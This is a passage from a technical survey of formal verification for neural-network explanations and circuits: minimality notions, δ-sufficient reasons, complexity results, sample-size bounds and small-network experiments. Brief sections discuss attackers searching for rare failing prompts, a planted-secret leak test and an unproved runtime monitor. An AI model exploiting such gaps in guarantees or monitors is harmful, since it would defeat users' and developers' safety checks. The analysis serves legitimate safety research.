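| Quasi-minimal | Removing one known component breaks the circuit | all six components | about log₂ n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | up to about n² |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} | n, if faithfulness is monotone |
| Smallest | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} | can be exponential |

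The whole network is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ breaks it, but it isn't locally minimal because removing v₆ does not. In {v₁, v₂, v₃}, removing any one component breaks the circuit, yet removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves {v₁}, which is faithful. The set {v₂, v₄} is faithful because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Neither component is faithful alone, so the set is subset-minimal, although it is twice the size of the smallest faithful circuit.

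On this network, greedy deletion returns five components when one would be enough. Removing any of the first five components from the full network breaks it, so the procedure removes only v₆, whatever order it follows. Further passes don't help.

### When one pass of deletion is enough

The procedure gets stuck because faithfulness is not monotone in this example. The circuit {v₁} is faithful, but adding v₂ changes its output to x₁ ⊕ x₂.

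If faithfulness were monotone, one pass would always reach a subset-minimal circuit, for the same reason as with input features. Whenever removing a component made a circuit unfaithful, every subset of that circuit without the component would be unfaithful too, so no group containing that component could be removed later.

Monotonicity holds again under the conditions that Hadad and colleagues set for robust circuits, which include free recombination of hidden values. A component added to a circuit computes its own value instead of receiving a patched one. Under free recombination, that value and the rest of the patch form another patch already covered by the original circuit's robustness guarantee, so the output stays within the tolerance.

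The XOR example permits only one patch, which sets every removed component to zero. When v₂ joins {v₁} and computes a 1, it produces a combination that {v₁} was not required to withstand. Requiring a circuit to withstand more patches therefore helps the search, but it also rules out some small circuits, so the smallest one that qualifies may be larger. Free recombination also rarely holds across layers, so greedy deletion on a real network may still stop before reaching a subset-minimal circuit.

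### Blocking sets and a lower bound on size

A developer can also use blocking sets to measure how much larger than necessary a circuit might be. A blocking set is a group of components of which every faithful circuit must include at least one. It corresponds to a contrastive reason for input features. If faithfulness is monotone, a developer can identify a blocking set with a single check, by removing the group from the whole network and testing whether the rest is still faithful. If it isn't, no smaller circuit that lacks the group can be faithful either.

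Every faithful circuit must therefore contain at least one component from every blocking set. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set of components that does this. This extends the hitting-set duality from input features to circuits.

Suppose a verifier finds that {A}, {B, C} and {D, E} are blocking sets. Any faithful circuit must contain A, at least one of B and C, and at least one of D and E, so it has at least three components. A four-component circuit found by greedy deletion is therefore at most one component too large. The developer can also use the verifier to check whether {A, B, D} is faithful. If so, it is a smallest faithful circuit. If not, there are more blocking sets to find, which may raise the lower bound above three.

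Hadad and colleagues' algorithm tests single components first, then pairs, then triples, and skips any group that contains a known blocking set. Checks on groups of the same size are independent, so they can run in parallel. The 31 neurons of their digit classifier form at most 4,991 groups of up to three. With 1,000 components, the number of groups rises to about 167 million, so the method suits small networks or coarse components. *FAME* measures a comparable gap in size for explanations over input features.

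The lower bound is wrong if faithfulness is not monotone. In the XOR network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the full network, so the test would report five separate blocking sets and give a lower bound of five components, even though the circuit {v₁} is faithful with only one.

### Guarantees that hold with probability δ

The size of an explanation is a separate matter from how often its guarantee holds. Let f be a model, x an input and S a set of features, and draw z at random from some distribution over inputs. S is a δ-sufficient reason for f(x) if:

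Pr[f(z) = f(x), given that zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S] ≥ δ.

Here δ is a probability, unlike the tolerance δ in the definitions of robust circuits. Setting δ = 1 gives the ordinary sufficient reason when every input in the domain has nonzero probability. The early theorems assume that each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others.

For f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) at the input (1,1,1), the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are {1,2} and {1,3}. Fixing only x₁ gives the output 1 for three of the four settings of x₂ and x₃, so {1} is a 0.75-sufficient reason, and it is half the size of either minimal reason. Izza and colleagues give an example with a lower exception rate, a decision tree in which two features together guarantee the prediction and one of them alone preserves it in 15 cases out of 16.

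Fixing more features can lower the probability that the output stays the same. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give a three-feature example in which the output is, in effect, 0 when exactly two features are 1, and 1 otherwise. The input (1,1,1) gives 1. With nothing fixed, five of the eight possible inputs give 1, so the probability is 5/8. Fixing x₁ = 1 lowers it to 1/2, because two of the four inputs with x₁ = 1 have exactly two 1s. Fixing two of the features also gives 1/2, and fixing all three gives 1.

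Suppose the user asks for δ = 5/8. The empty set qualifies, but greedy deletion starts with all three features and stops there, because freeing any one of them lowers the probability to 1/2. It fails for the same reason as in the XOR network. The failure may be unusual in practice, since Izza and colleagues found that greedy deletion usually returned subset-minimal sets for decision trees and several other simple classifiers.

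The same effect matters for safety even when nobody is looking for a small explanation. Suppose an activation condition leads to a harmless answer on 99.9% of the prompts that meet it. Of a million such prompts, 1,000 get harmful answers. If all 1,000 are in a language that accounts for only 2,000 of the million prompts, speakers of that language get harmful answers half the time. Unlike a proof without exceptions, a 99.9% guarantee over all such prompts doesn't carry over to every subgroup.

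### Hardness of finding δ-sufficient reasons

Weakening the guarantee often doesn't make an explanation easier to compute. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) study models written as logical formulas, which can be converted into neural networks. For any δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, they prove that deciding whether a δ-sufficient reason of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. The NP part comes from choosing the features. PP is the class of questions such as "Do more than half of all inputs give the output 1?" Theorists believe it is harder than NP. Checking one given set exactly is PP-hard, because with 100 free features there are about 10³⁰ inputs to count, and a single input can determine whether the proportion reaches δ.

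Few users would care about a single input out of 10³⁰. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also study a version with a gap γ, in which the checker must accept sets with a probability of at least δ and reject those below δ − γ, but may answer either way in between. The checker can then use sampling. It draws random inputs that agree with x on S, runs the model on them, and accepts if the share with the same output as x is at least δ − γ/2. A standard bound shows that 2 ln(3)/γ² samples keep the chance of a wrong answer to at most one in three. For γ = 0.1 that is 220 samples, whatever the size of the model. Reducing the chance of error to 5% takes about 6/γ² samples, which is 600 for γ = 0.1 and six million for γ = 0.001.

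Sampling makes checking easy, but finding a small set is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest for any α above 0, where d is the number of features. This holds even with the gap. Their proof turns a Boolean formula Φ into a model that outputs 1 if either of two things happens:

- Φ is true, where each variable of Φ is the AND of several separate input features.
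- Every feature in a long additional list is 1.

The input to explain has every feature set to 1. Suppose Φ has ten variables, each the AND of ten features. If some assignment makes Φ true, fix all the features of the variables that the assignment sets to 1, which is at most 100 features. Each remaining variable equals 1 with probability only 1/1,024, so Φ is true more than 99% of the time. If no assignment makes Φ true, the output can be 1 only when every feature on the additional list is 1. With 10,002 features on that list, fixing any 10,000 features or fewer leaves at least two of them random, so the probability is at most 1/4. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 100 of the smallest set would therefore solve the SAT problem by determining whether Φ can be true.

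For decision trees, it is easy to compute the probability for a given set of features, because each input follows exactly one path and one can count the inputs on each path. It is also easy to find a subset-minimal reason when δ = 1, because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. This property can fail when δ is below 1, and Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason for every tree and every δ. Finding the smallest δ-sufficient reason is hard for every fixed δ, including 1.

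Arenas and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for finding subset-minimal reasons in two restricted classes of decision trees. In the first, changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. In the second, every branch shares only a few features with the rest of the tree. Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider, in *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models*, give fixed-parameter algorithms for decision trees, lists and sets, none of which resembles a language model.

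A developer who already has a candidate condition can skip the search and estimate its probability by sampling, which requires only running the model. This is the main practical advantage of the probabilistic version.

### Averages over a dataset

Bassan, Huang and Katz found a version of the problem that is tractable even for neural networks. They look for a single set of features S that works well on average over a dataset, rather than one that explains a single prediction. For each input x in the dataset, there is some probability that a random input from the dataset has the same output as x, given that it agrees with x on S. S is a global δ-sufficient reason if the average of this probability over all x is at least δ.

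The average never falls when S grows, even though the probability for a single input can. The example from Arenas and colleagues shows both, taking all eight inputs as the dataset:

| Features fixed | Probability at (1,1,1) | Average over all eight inputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | 0.531 |
| any one | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| any two | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

Fixing S groups the dataset's inputs by their values on S. The average is the chance that a random input and a random member of its group have the same output. Also fixing x₁ splits each group in two. Outputs may become more mixed in one half, as they do here for x₁ = 1, but they then become more uniform in the other, and the gain is at least as large as the loss.

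Because the average is monotone, greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal set. Each check takes polynomial time, since it only involves running the model on the dataset and comparing outputs within groups. The corresponding task for one prediction is NP-hard for neural networks, even on a fixed dataset.

To approximate the smallest global set, Bassan, Huang and Katz start with no features and repeatedly add the one that raises the average most. If the features are independent and the dataset is fixed, the resulting set's size is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. For contrastive reasons, this factor grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size (ln(10,000) is about 9). For sufficient reasons, the bound has an additional term, which can be large when a feature's contribution depends heavily on which others are already in the set. For a single prediction, no polynomial-time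 algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains only one input. The independence assumption fits text poorly because each word depends strongly on its neighbours.

There may also be a great many subset-minimal sets. When a global set has to work without exception and every combination of features is possible, there is only one. Bassan, Huang and Katz show that for δ below 1 the number can grow like 2ⁿ/√n, which for 20 features is in the hundreds of thousands. Greedy deletion returns one of these sets, and there is no reason to think that it, rather than another, is the mechanism the model uses.

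They describe the dataset as a "practical proxy" for the true distribution, but it is a weak proxy for safety purposes. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 prompts and no two share the same first 20 words. If we fix the first 20 words, each prompt is compared only with itself, so the average is exactly 1 for any model. This result is correct for the 10,000 prompts, but it gives no information about a new prompt with a different beginning, or even one with the same beginning and a different ending.

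Averaging also hides failures. An average of 0.999 is compatible with an explanation that almost always fails for one input in a thousand. If those inputs are the dangerous ones, the high average is misleading.

### What a probability allows when harm is rare

To make a claim about unseen inputs, the developer needs a fresh random sample from the distribution the system will encounter in use. The claim is then statistical, and its strength can be quantified.

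Suppose an activation condition guarantees a harmless answer with probability at least δ = 0.999, and a tenth of the ten million prompts a service receives each day meet the condition. The guarantee allows up to 1,000 harmful answers a day to those one million prompts and doesn't cover the other nine million. That rate might be acceptable for rude replies but not for instructions that could help someone make a weapon.

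Supporting such a δ with 95% confidence takes about 3/δ independent trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in N trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. So after N trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. The confidence describes the method, which would produce a run with no failures less than 5% of the time if the true rate were higher than that.

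| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |

A single failure raises the bound from about 3/N to 4.7/N. Trials must also be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of 100 prompts don't count as 3,000 trials.

Searching for a condition and testing it on the same sample invalidates the calculation. Suppose a program runs 3,000 trials on each of 1,000 candidate conditions, all with true failure rates just above 1 in 1,000. About 50 will pass by luck. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen condition on new data. Alternatively, the developer can make each test strict enough to keep the total chance of a false pass at 5%, which takes about 9,900 trials without a failure per candidate.

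### When an attacker chooses the inputs

All these calculations assume that inputs are drawn at random from a known distribution, but an attacker can search for failures deliberately. Even someone who only tries random prompts from that distribution has a 63% chance of hitting a 1-in-1,000 failure within 1,000 attempts. An attacker who finds a prompt that causes a failure can reuse it and share it with others. The failure rate among that attacker's requests can then be close to 100%, even though the 99.9% guarantee still holds for the original distribution.

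Feng and Stiller's experiments with planted secrets included cases in which only one of 4,096 prompts caused a leak. A random prompt from that set has a 0.9998 probability of not causing a leak, but anyone who knows the one that does can use it to get the secret.

If an attacker can choose any input, the guarantee must hold for every input in the domain rather than for random inputs, which brings back the exact problem and its coNP checks. The claim can still be probabilistic if the randomness comes from something the attacker does not control, such as the model's sampling of tokens. The developer would prove that for every prompt in the domain, the chance of a harmful answer is at most, say, one in a million. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts would then succeed with a probability of at most 1%, whatever prompts they choose, provided the model samples with fresh randomness each time.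 The safety argument must also include a limit on the number of attempts, because the bound would be useless after a million.

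## Experiments proving conditions on inputs and hidden activations

Worst-case theorems do not establish how much a verifier can prove about the networks people actually train. Experiments have mostly used small image classifiers, along with a few text classifiers that label text "positive" or "negative". Some fix part of the input, as the original theory does, while others state a condition on the hidden activations. In both cases, a valid proof can apply to only a very small region, so the size of the region matters as much as the proof.

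### Words that fix the label of a review

In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) computed sufficient reasons for networks that label film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. The networks had three to six layers and at most 20,000 parameters, whereas GPT-2, a small language model, has more than 100 million. Each network took up to 100 words as input and represented each word by an embedding of five numbers. For 40 texts from each of three collections, the method searched for the smallest set of words that would keep the label fixed while the embeddings of the other words varied. Two verifiers, Marabou and Neurify, checked the candidate sets.

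The results depended heavily on how far the other embeddings could move. At a radius of 0.1, the smallest explanation for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was the whole review, which proves only that the label stays the same if no word changes. When the radius rose from 0.01 to 0.1, the typical explanation grew from 5 to 7.5 words, and the time for the faster of two algorithms grew from about 8 seconds to 42 minutes. Times also varied greatly between texts. On one tweet, the basic hitting-set algorithm reached its two-hour limit, a version that used quick adversarial attacks to find counterexamples took 25 minutes, and the other algorithm finished in under half a second.

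For most experiments, La Malfa and colleagues replaced the radius with a box around the embeddings of each word's k nearest neighbours. A proof over these boxes covers every combination of the neighbouring words. For a 25-word text with five words fixed and 15 options for each of the other 20, that is about 3 × 10²³ texts, too many to run one by one. These texts are still a tiny share of the domain, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words can form 10¹⁰⁰ texts of that length.

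La Malfa and colleagues also used the boxes to test explanations from Anchors, the sampling method. On fully connected networks trained on film reviews, Anchors' explanations had an average precision of 99.6%, but only 12.5% of them held throughout the boxes. On convolutional networks, the precision was 99.5% and none of the explanations held. High precision on samples was a poor guide to what the verifier could prove, although some of the failures may lie at points that match no word.

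The method can also prove that permitted replacements of certain words do not change a label. Suppose a film review's label should not depend on who directed the film. The user excludes all names from the explanation and reruns the search. If the search finds a sufficient set of other words, no permitted replacement of the names can change the label. If no such set exists, some permitted replacement does change it. La Malfa and colleagues found that no such set exists for a review that mentions Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor, and they classify that decision as biased.

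### Freeing many pixels at once

The standard deletion procedure calls the verifier once per feature, which is slow for images. Testing every pixel separately and freeing all those that pass is unsound, because two pixels that are harmless separately can change the label together. *FAME* avoids this problem with bound propagation, which passes upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer. For each rival class, this gives a linear upper bound on the rival's lead over the correct class. The bound shows the correct class's margin and how much of it each pixel could use up.

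In *FAME*'s example, the correct class has a margin of 10 against rival A and 20 against rival B:

| Pixel | Cost against A | Cost against B | Largest share of a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

A greedy search frees pixel 3 first, because it uses the smallest share of any margin. It then frees pixel 1, which brings the total reductions in the margins to 5 and 11. Freeing pixel 2 as well would bring the reduction against A to 12, more than the margin of 10, so pixel 2 stays fixed, even though each of the three pixels would have passed if tested alone.

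The limits are loose when every pixel can vary, so *FAME* first assumes that only a few pixels vary at a time. Once it has freed a batch, it recomputes the limits and looks for another batch. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels one by one.

The explanation this produces is sufficient, but it may contain pixels that an exact verifier could remove. To estimate how many, *FAME* frees each remaining pixel in turn and attacks the network. If an attack changes the label, that pixel has to stay. The number of pixels for which no attack succeeds is an upper limit on how many could still be removed, and an exact verifier then checks those pixels. The table compares *FAME* with VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX that uses Marabou. The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and brightness can vary by 5% for the digits and 1% for the signs.

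| Network | VeriX+ | *FAME* | Worst-case gap | Size after exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 44 | 224 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 104 | 114 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 12 | 333 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 220 | 322 |

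The exact check removed about nine pixels on the convolutional digit network and less than one, on average, on the other three. The fast method therefore kept far fewer unnecessary pixels than the worst-case figures allow. The exact check was slow, though, and brought the total time on the convolutional sign network to 138 seconds. On the fully connected sign network, *FAME*'s explanations were larger than those from VeriX+ even after the exact check, because an image can have many subset-minimal reasons of different sizes.

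The networks are very small. The fully connected digit classifier has two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The largest network, ResNet-2B, has five convolutional layers and two linear ones, and classifies small colour photographs. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on ResNet-2B, so the gap between them and *FAME* could not be measured there. At a brightness change of 2/255, a single round of *FAME* freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476 and took 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. The paper also reports an average of 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which adds a final one-by-one test. That test can only free more pixels, so the averages of 476 and 241 presumably cover different sets of images.

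Even at the larger of these averages, more than half the image stays fixed and the rest varies by less than 1%, so the label is guaranteed only in a small neighbourhood of one photograph. *FAME* could in principle handle discrete features such as words by treating them as intervals, but its experiments use only images.

### Mining conditions with decision trees

Conditions on hidden activations are more promising for covering a whole domain, but it is hard to find a good one among the huge number of possibilities. Prophecy, the tool by Gopinath and colleagues, finds candidates by looking at data:

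1. Run the network on a large set of inputs and record the activations at one layer.
2. Label each input according to whether the output has the desired property.
3. Train a decision tree to predict these labels from the activations.
4. Turn each path through the tree into a rule, such as "neuron 3 is above 0.7 and neuron 8 is below 2". Keep only the rules that make no mistakes on the training data.
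5. Test the rules on new data, and ask Marabou to prove the rule that applies to the most training inputs.

Every surviving rule has 100% training precision by construction, meaning every training input that matches the rule has the predicted label. A rule's recall is the share of inputs with that label that match it.

Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a digit classifier with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers of 32 and 10 neurons. A rule for the digit 2, based on which neurons in the 32-neuron layer are on or off, matched 917 training images. On new images, its precision fell to 94.66% and its recall was 18.44%. A rule for the digit 5, based on numerical thresholds in the 10-neuron layer, matched 4,332 training images. On new images, its precision was 100% and its recall was 78.18%.

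Marabou proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds. On the rule for 2, it proved that the digits 4 to 9 could not outscore 2, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The whole attempt took 20 minutes. The test errors of the rule for 2 do not necessarily refute it. The test counts a 7 that the network mistakes for a 2 as an error, because Prophecy learned the rule from images that the network classified correctly, but the proof only requires the network to output 2.

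### What the proof about the digit 5 covers

Marabou proved the rule only for images whose pixels and activations stay within limits taken from the training data. Prophecy sets these limits by recording the minimum and maximum of each pixel and each neuron in the layer across all the training images that match the rule. If some pixel was black in all 4,332 of those images, the proof does not cover an image where that pixel is grey, even if the image matches the rule.

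The recall of 78.18% therefore describes the rule as Prophecy mined it, and the proved region may contain fewer of the new images. Prophecy can optionally measure the coverage of proved regions, but the paper does not give that figure for this rule. Even with the full 78% recall, the rule would apply to less than 8% of all the images, because about one digit in ten is a 5.

The rule is also close to a restatement of the output. Its layer has ten neurons and is the last one in the paper's description of the network, so these neurons presumably hold the scores for the ten digits. The rule requires neuron 5 to be above about 2,203, and neurons 0 to 4 and 6 to 8 to be below limits that are all under 1,779. If these are the scores, the rule already guarantees that 5 scores higher than every other digit except 9, so only the comparison with 9 remains to be proved. This probably helps explain why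 the proof was fast and the precision was perfect.

When Marabou fails to prove a rule over the whole region, Prophecy shrinks the region and tries again. It first fixes the layer's activations at their values for one training image but lets the pixels vary. If that proof also fails, it fixes the pixels too. The last proof always succeeds because it covers only one image, which the network has already classified, so it is no more informative than running the network once.

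Another example in the paper shows that "correct" can be hard to define. Gopinath and colleagues wanted to prove that a network predicts the noise from an aircraft wing to within 0.192 of the true value. They could not give the verifier this property because nobody knows the true value for every input in a region. Instead, they required the prediction to stay within the range seen in training, extended by 0.192 at each end. A prediction can meet this requirement and still be badly wrong. The same difficulty would arise in proving that a language model always answers truthfully.

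### Rules for a vision-language model

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They used CLIP to label pictures as cars or trucks and looked for rules that would predict whether its label was right. CLIP was right on 98% of the available pictures, so they selected 400 that it labelled correctly and 97 that it mislabelled. For each picture, they recorded all 263,168 activations at one point in the image encoder. Recording took 262 seconds in total, and finding the rules took another 81 seconds.

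| What the rule predicts | Training precision | Precision on new images | Recall on new images | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 100% | 94.66% | 18.44% | against six of nine rivals, within limits |
| Digit 5 | 100% | 100% | 78.18% | complete, within limits |
| CLIP is right | 100% | 66.99% | 69.00% | no attempt |
| CLIP is wrong | 100% | 36.36% | 8.16% | no attempt |

The test figures do not support the potential that Gopinath and colleagues see in the CLIP rules. Judging by these figures, the test set had 149 images, and CLIP labelled 100 of them (67%) correctly. The rule for correct labels matched 103 images, and CLIP was right on 69 of these (also 67%), so a match did not make a correct label more likely. The rule for wrong labels matched only 11 images, four of which CLIP had labelled wrongly.

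With about 350 training images and 263,168 activations to choose from, a decision tree can easily find thresholds that separate the two groups by chance. Language models have many activations too, so a developer who mined conditions from a few hundred harmful answers would face the same problem. Trying to prove a rule would expose it if it were false, but this experiment did not use a verifier.

Prophecy also includes a monitor that runs alongside a network and labels each output "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain". The monitor counts the rules for correct behaviour and the rules for incorrect behaviour that the input matches, and chooses the label with more matches. It uses mined rules whether or not anyone has proved them, so its labels are not guaranteed to be right.

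### Removing neurons from a pattern

When neurons are dropped from a condition, it applies to at least as many inputs as before. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) use this in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* to cover more inputs. Their on/off patterns can include neurons from every hidden layer. To build a starting pattern for a class, they mark a neuron as on or off if it has that state on, say, 99% of the class's training inputs. Each neuron can therefore exclude up to 1% of those inputs. If 100 neurons each excluded 1% independently, only about 37% of the class's inputs would match the whole pattern.

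Their simplest algorithm applies the deletion procedure to the neurons in the pattern, and one pass gives a subset-minimal pattern. Monotonicity, which often fails for circuits, holds here because adding a requirement to a pattern can only shrink the set of inputs that the proof must cover.

For example, in the two-layer network where "w₁ on" guarantees class 1, the procedure starts from the pattern "v₁ on, v₂ off, w₁ on, w₂ off", which covers 25% of inputs. It can drop v₁ and then v₂, since w₁ still exceeds w₂. It has to keep w₁, because both scores can be 0 without it, but it can drop w₂. The result, "w₁ on", covers 44%. In the opposite order, the procedure drops w₂ and w₁ and has to keep v₁ and v₂, so the coverage stays at 25%. Both results are subset-minimal, and the one closer to the output again has more coverage.

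A second algorithm frees random groups of neurons, which takes fewer verifier calls when the final pattern is small. A third uses adversarial examples to estimate which neurons matter and calls the verifier only at the end. If a misclassified input differs from a proved pattern in only one neuron, the pattern has to keep that neuron, because freeing it would make the pattern include that input.

Geng and colleagues illustrate the gain in coverage on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance network for drones. They take one kind of head-on encounter and look at the region in which the network should advise a weak left turn:

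| What the verifier used | Share of the region it could prove |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods of three chosen inputs | 4.23% |
| One pattern shared by the three inputs | 10.61% |
| A pattern from all inputs in the region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after removing neurons | 32.43% |

The nearly eightfold rise in coverage is strong evidence that conditions on activations can cover more of the region than neighbourhoods of individual inputs can. But two-thirds of the region still has no proof, and the network is simple, with only a handful of inputs. Geng and colleagues also report that minimal patterns enlarge the provable region by several orders of magnitude compared with earlier patterns. Even that increase can leave most of the domain uncovered if the original region was tiny.

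When a pattern alone does not guarantee the class, the user can add a limit on the distance from a chosen input. A small enough limit always makes the proof succeed but removes most of the coverage. The researchers also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, and found that the selected neurons corresponded to recognisable visual features. Verifiers could not handle a network of that size, so those patterns remain unproved.

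### Prototypes and concepts

Some networks have designs that make proofs easier. A prototype-based network compares parts of an image's hidden representation with stored parts of training images, called prototypes, and classifies the image by their similarity. The justification given for a decision is usually the set of prototypes that matched best. Soria and colleagues found that this can mislead, because two images can have the same justification and get different labels. Their abductive latent explanations include enough facts about the hidden representation to guarantee the label.

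Computing these explanations doesn't require a solver, because the step from similarities to labels is simple. For example, suppose the score for "sparrow" is 2s₁ and the score for "finch" is s₂ + s₃, where each similarity s lies between 0 and 1. If s₁ = 0.9, "sparrow" scores 1.8, but "finch" could still score 2. If s₂ = 0.5 as well, "finch" can score at most 1.5, so the label must be "sparrow". Ordinary language models have many layers of attention between a hidden state and the finished text, so no such short calculation is available for them.

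In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explain a model's labels using concepts that a person can name, such as "harbour" or "forest". They represent each concept as a direction in the model's activations, which they find with the help of CLIP's text encoder. They erase a concept by removing its component from the activations. A set of concepts is a sufficient reason if the label stays the same whichever of the other concepts they erase. For images that a model correctly labelled as ships, "harbour" alone was one of the explanations.

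With 150 concepts, two of which the model keeps, there are about 4 × 10⁴⁴ ways to erase some of the others. Canizales and colleagues test only one, which is erasing all of them. This is enough if the model is monotone, meaning that restoring a concept never moves the label away from the original one. They checked this by restoring up to ten random concepts at a time. The label stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the model and the behaviour. Each failed check is a counterexample to the explanation being tested, so these explanations are not proved, and some are false. They acknowledge that their evidence supports the guarantee only probabilistically. Their contrastive explanations are better supported, because one erasure that changes the label is sufficient evidence.

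For most of the behaviours studied, ten or fewer explanations covered every image, meaning that at least one of them passed the single test on each image. This is weaker than an activation condition, under which any new image with the right activations will get the same label. However, Canizales and colleagues found that the most common explanations were usually similar across two separate halves of the images, which suggests that these explanations capture something general about the model.

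Some of the common explanations were strange. For example, one model labelled satellite pictures as farmland based on the concept "fairy" or "coal". The model may rely on irrelevant cues, or the directions may not represent the concepts they are named after. A safety claim based on a concept such as "dangerous request" would have to rule out the second possibility.

### How much of the domain the proofs cover

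A successful proof is weak evidence by itself, because several of these methods can keep shrinking the claim until the proof succeeds. La Malfa and colleagues' method can end up fixing every word of the review, Prophecy can end up covering a single image, and Geng and colleagues' patterns can end up covering a very small neighbourhood. A developer who reports that a verifier has proved a condition should therefore also report the share of the domain that the proved region covers, measured on data not used to find the condition.

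A rule with high coverage can also explain little. Of the two digit rules, the one with the higher recall nearly restated the output. A similar condition on a language model's final layer would establish little more than which token comes next, which anyone can read from the logits.

None of these studies proves an activation condition for a model that generates text. La Malfa and colleagues come closest in subject matter because they study text classifiers, but their proofs fix input words and guarantee one of two labels. Gopinath and colleagues list large language models as future work for Prophecy. Canizales and colleagues also plan to extend their method to these models, and expect to need explanations that include time because the models' behaviour develops over a sequence of tokens.

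## Experiments proving that circuits match the whole network

A claim about a circuit is harder to verify than a condition on one layer because it compares the circuit's computation with the whole network's. At the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Hadad and colleagues presented the first method that uses neural-network verifiers to find circuits. Their experiments use small image networks, but other researchers have begun to run similar checks on parts of language models.

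### Joining the circuit to the network

Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time. To compare two, Hadad and colleagues build a single larger model:

1. Copy the circuit, with everything outside it set to zero.
2. Connect the copy and the original network to the same input, so that the joined model produces two sets of outputs.
3. Give the verifier a region of inputs, such as every image within a small distance of a few chosen ones.
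4. Ask it for an input in the region on which the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. If it proves that there is none, the circuit is input-robust over that region.

Because the network and the circuit receive the same input, a verifier can prove a much tighter bound on the difference between their outputs. Take again the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), with the first neuron as the circuit and inputs from 0.8 to 1.2. The network's output lies between 0.8 and 1.4, and the circuit's between 0.8 and 1.2. From these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 0.6. But for any given x, they differ by ReLU(x − 1), which never exceeds 0.2 on these inputs. A verifier that keeps track of x can therefore prove that the circuit matches the network within a tolerance of 0.3.

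To check patching-robustness, the joined model runs the circuit on a fixed reference image and the full network on a second image that can vary within a region. The model copies the second image's activations into the parts of the network outside the circuit, and the verifier compares the result with the network's normal output on the reference image. A version with three branches checks both kinds of robustness at once.

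The experiments use the verifier α,β-CROWN, which relies on bound propagation. If the bounds are too loose to settle a check, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. The circuit search uses the usual deletion procedure, starting from the last layer, and allows 45 seconds of case-splitting per check. As with input features, a check that times out can make the circuit larger but not invalid.

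### Results on four image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and runway images (TaxiNet, where the network predicts a number used to steer a taxiing aircraft). The circuits consisted of neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others. Each circuit had to match the network around a group of three test images, which came from a single class in the classification tasks. Each dataset had at least 100 groups.

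The baseline ran the same deletion procedure but compared the outputs only on the three images themselves. The verifier then checked whether the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Dataset | Units in network | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time | Certified circuit: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
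| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

(The paper gives the digit network 31 units in one place and 34 in another. Its layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34.)

All the certified circuits were robust, and they were only 2% to 26% larger than the sampled ones. On the digits, a certified circuit typically kept nearly all of the sampled circuit's neurons and added about four.

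The low percentages for the sampled circuits reflect real failures, but they understate how well sampling can work. Deletion removes components until the next removal would break the tolerance, so the finished circuit may differ from the network by 1.99 when the limit is 2. A tiny change to the image can then push the difference over the limit. A baseline that also sampled nearby images, or used a slightly stricter tolerance during the search, would probably have passed more often, though it still would not have provided a proof.

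### Small regions and one logit

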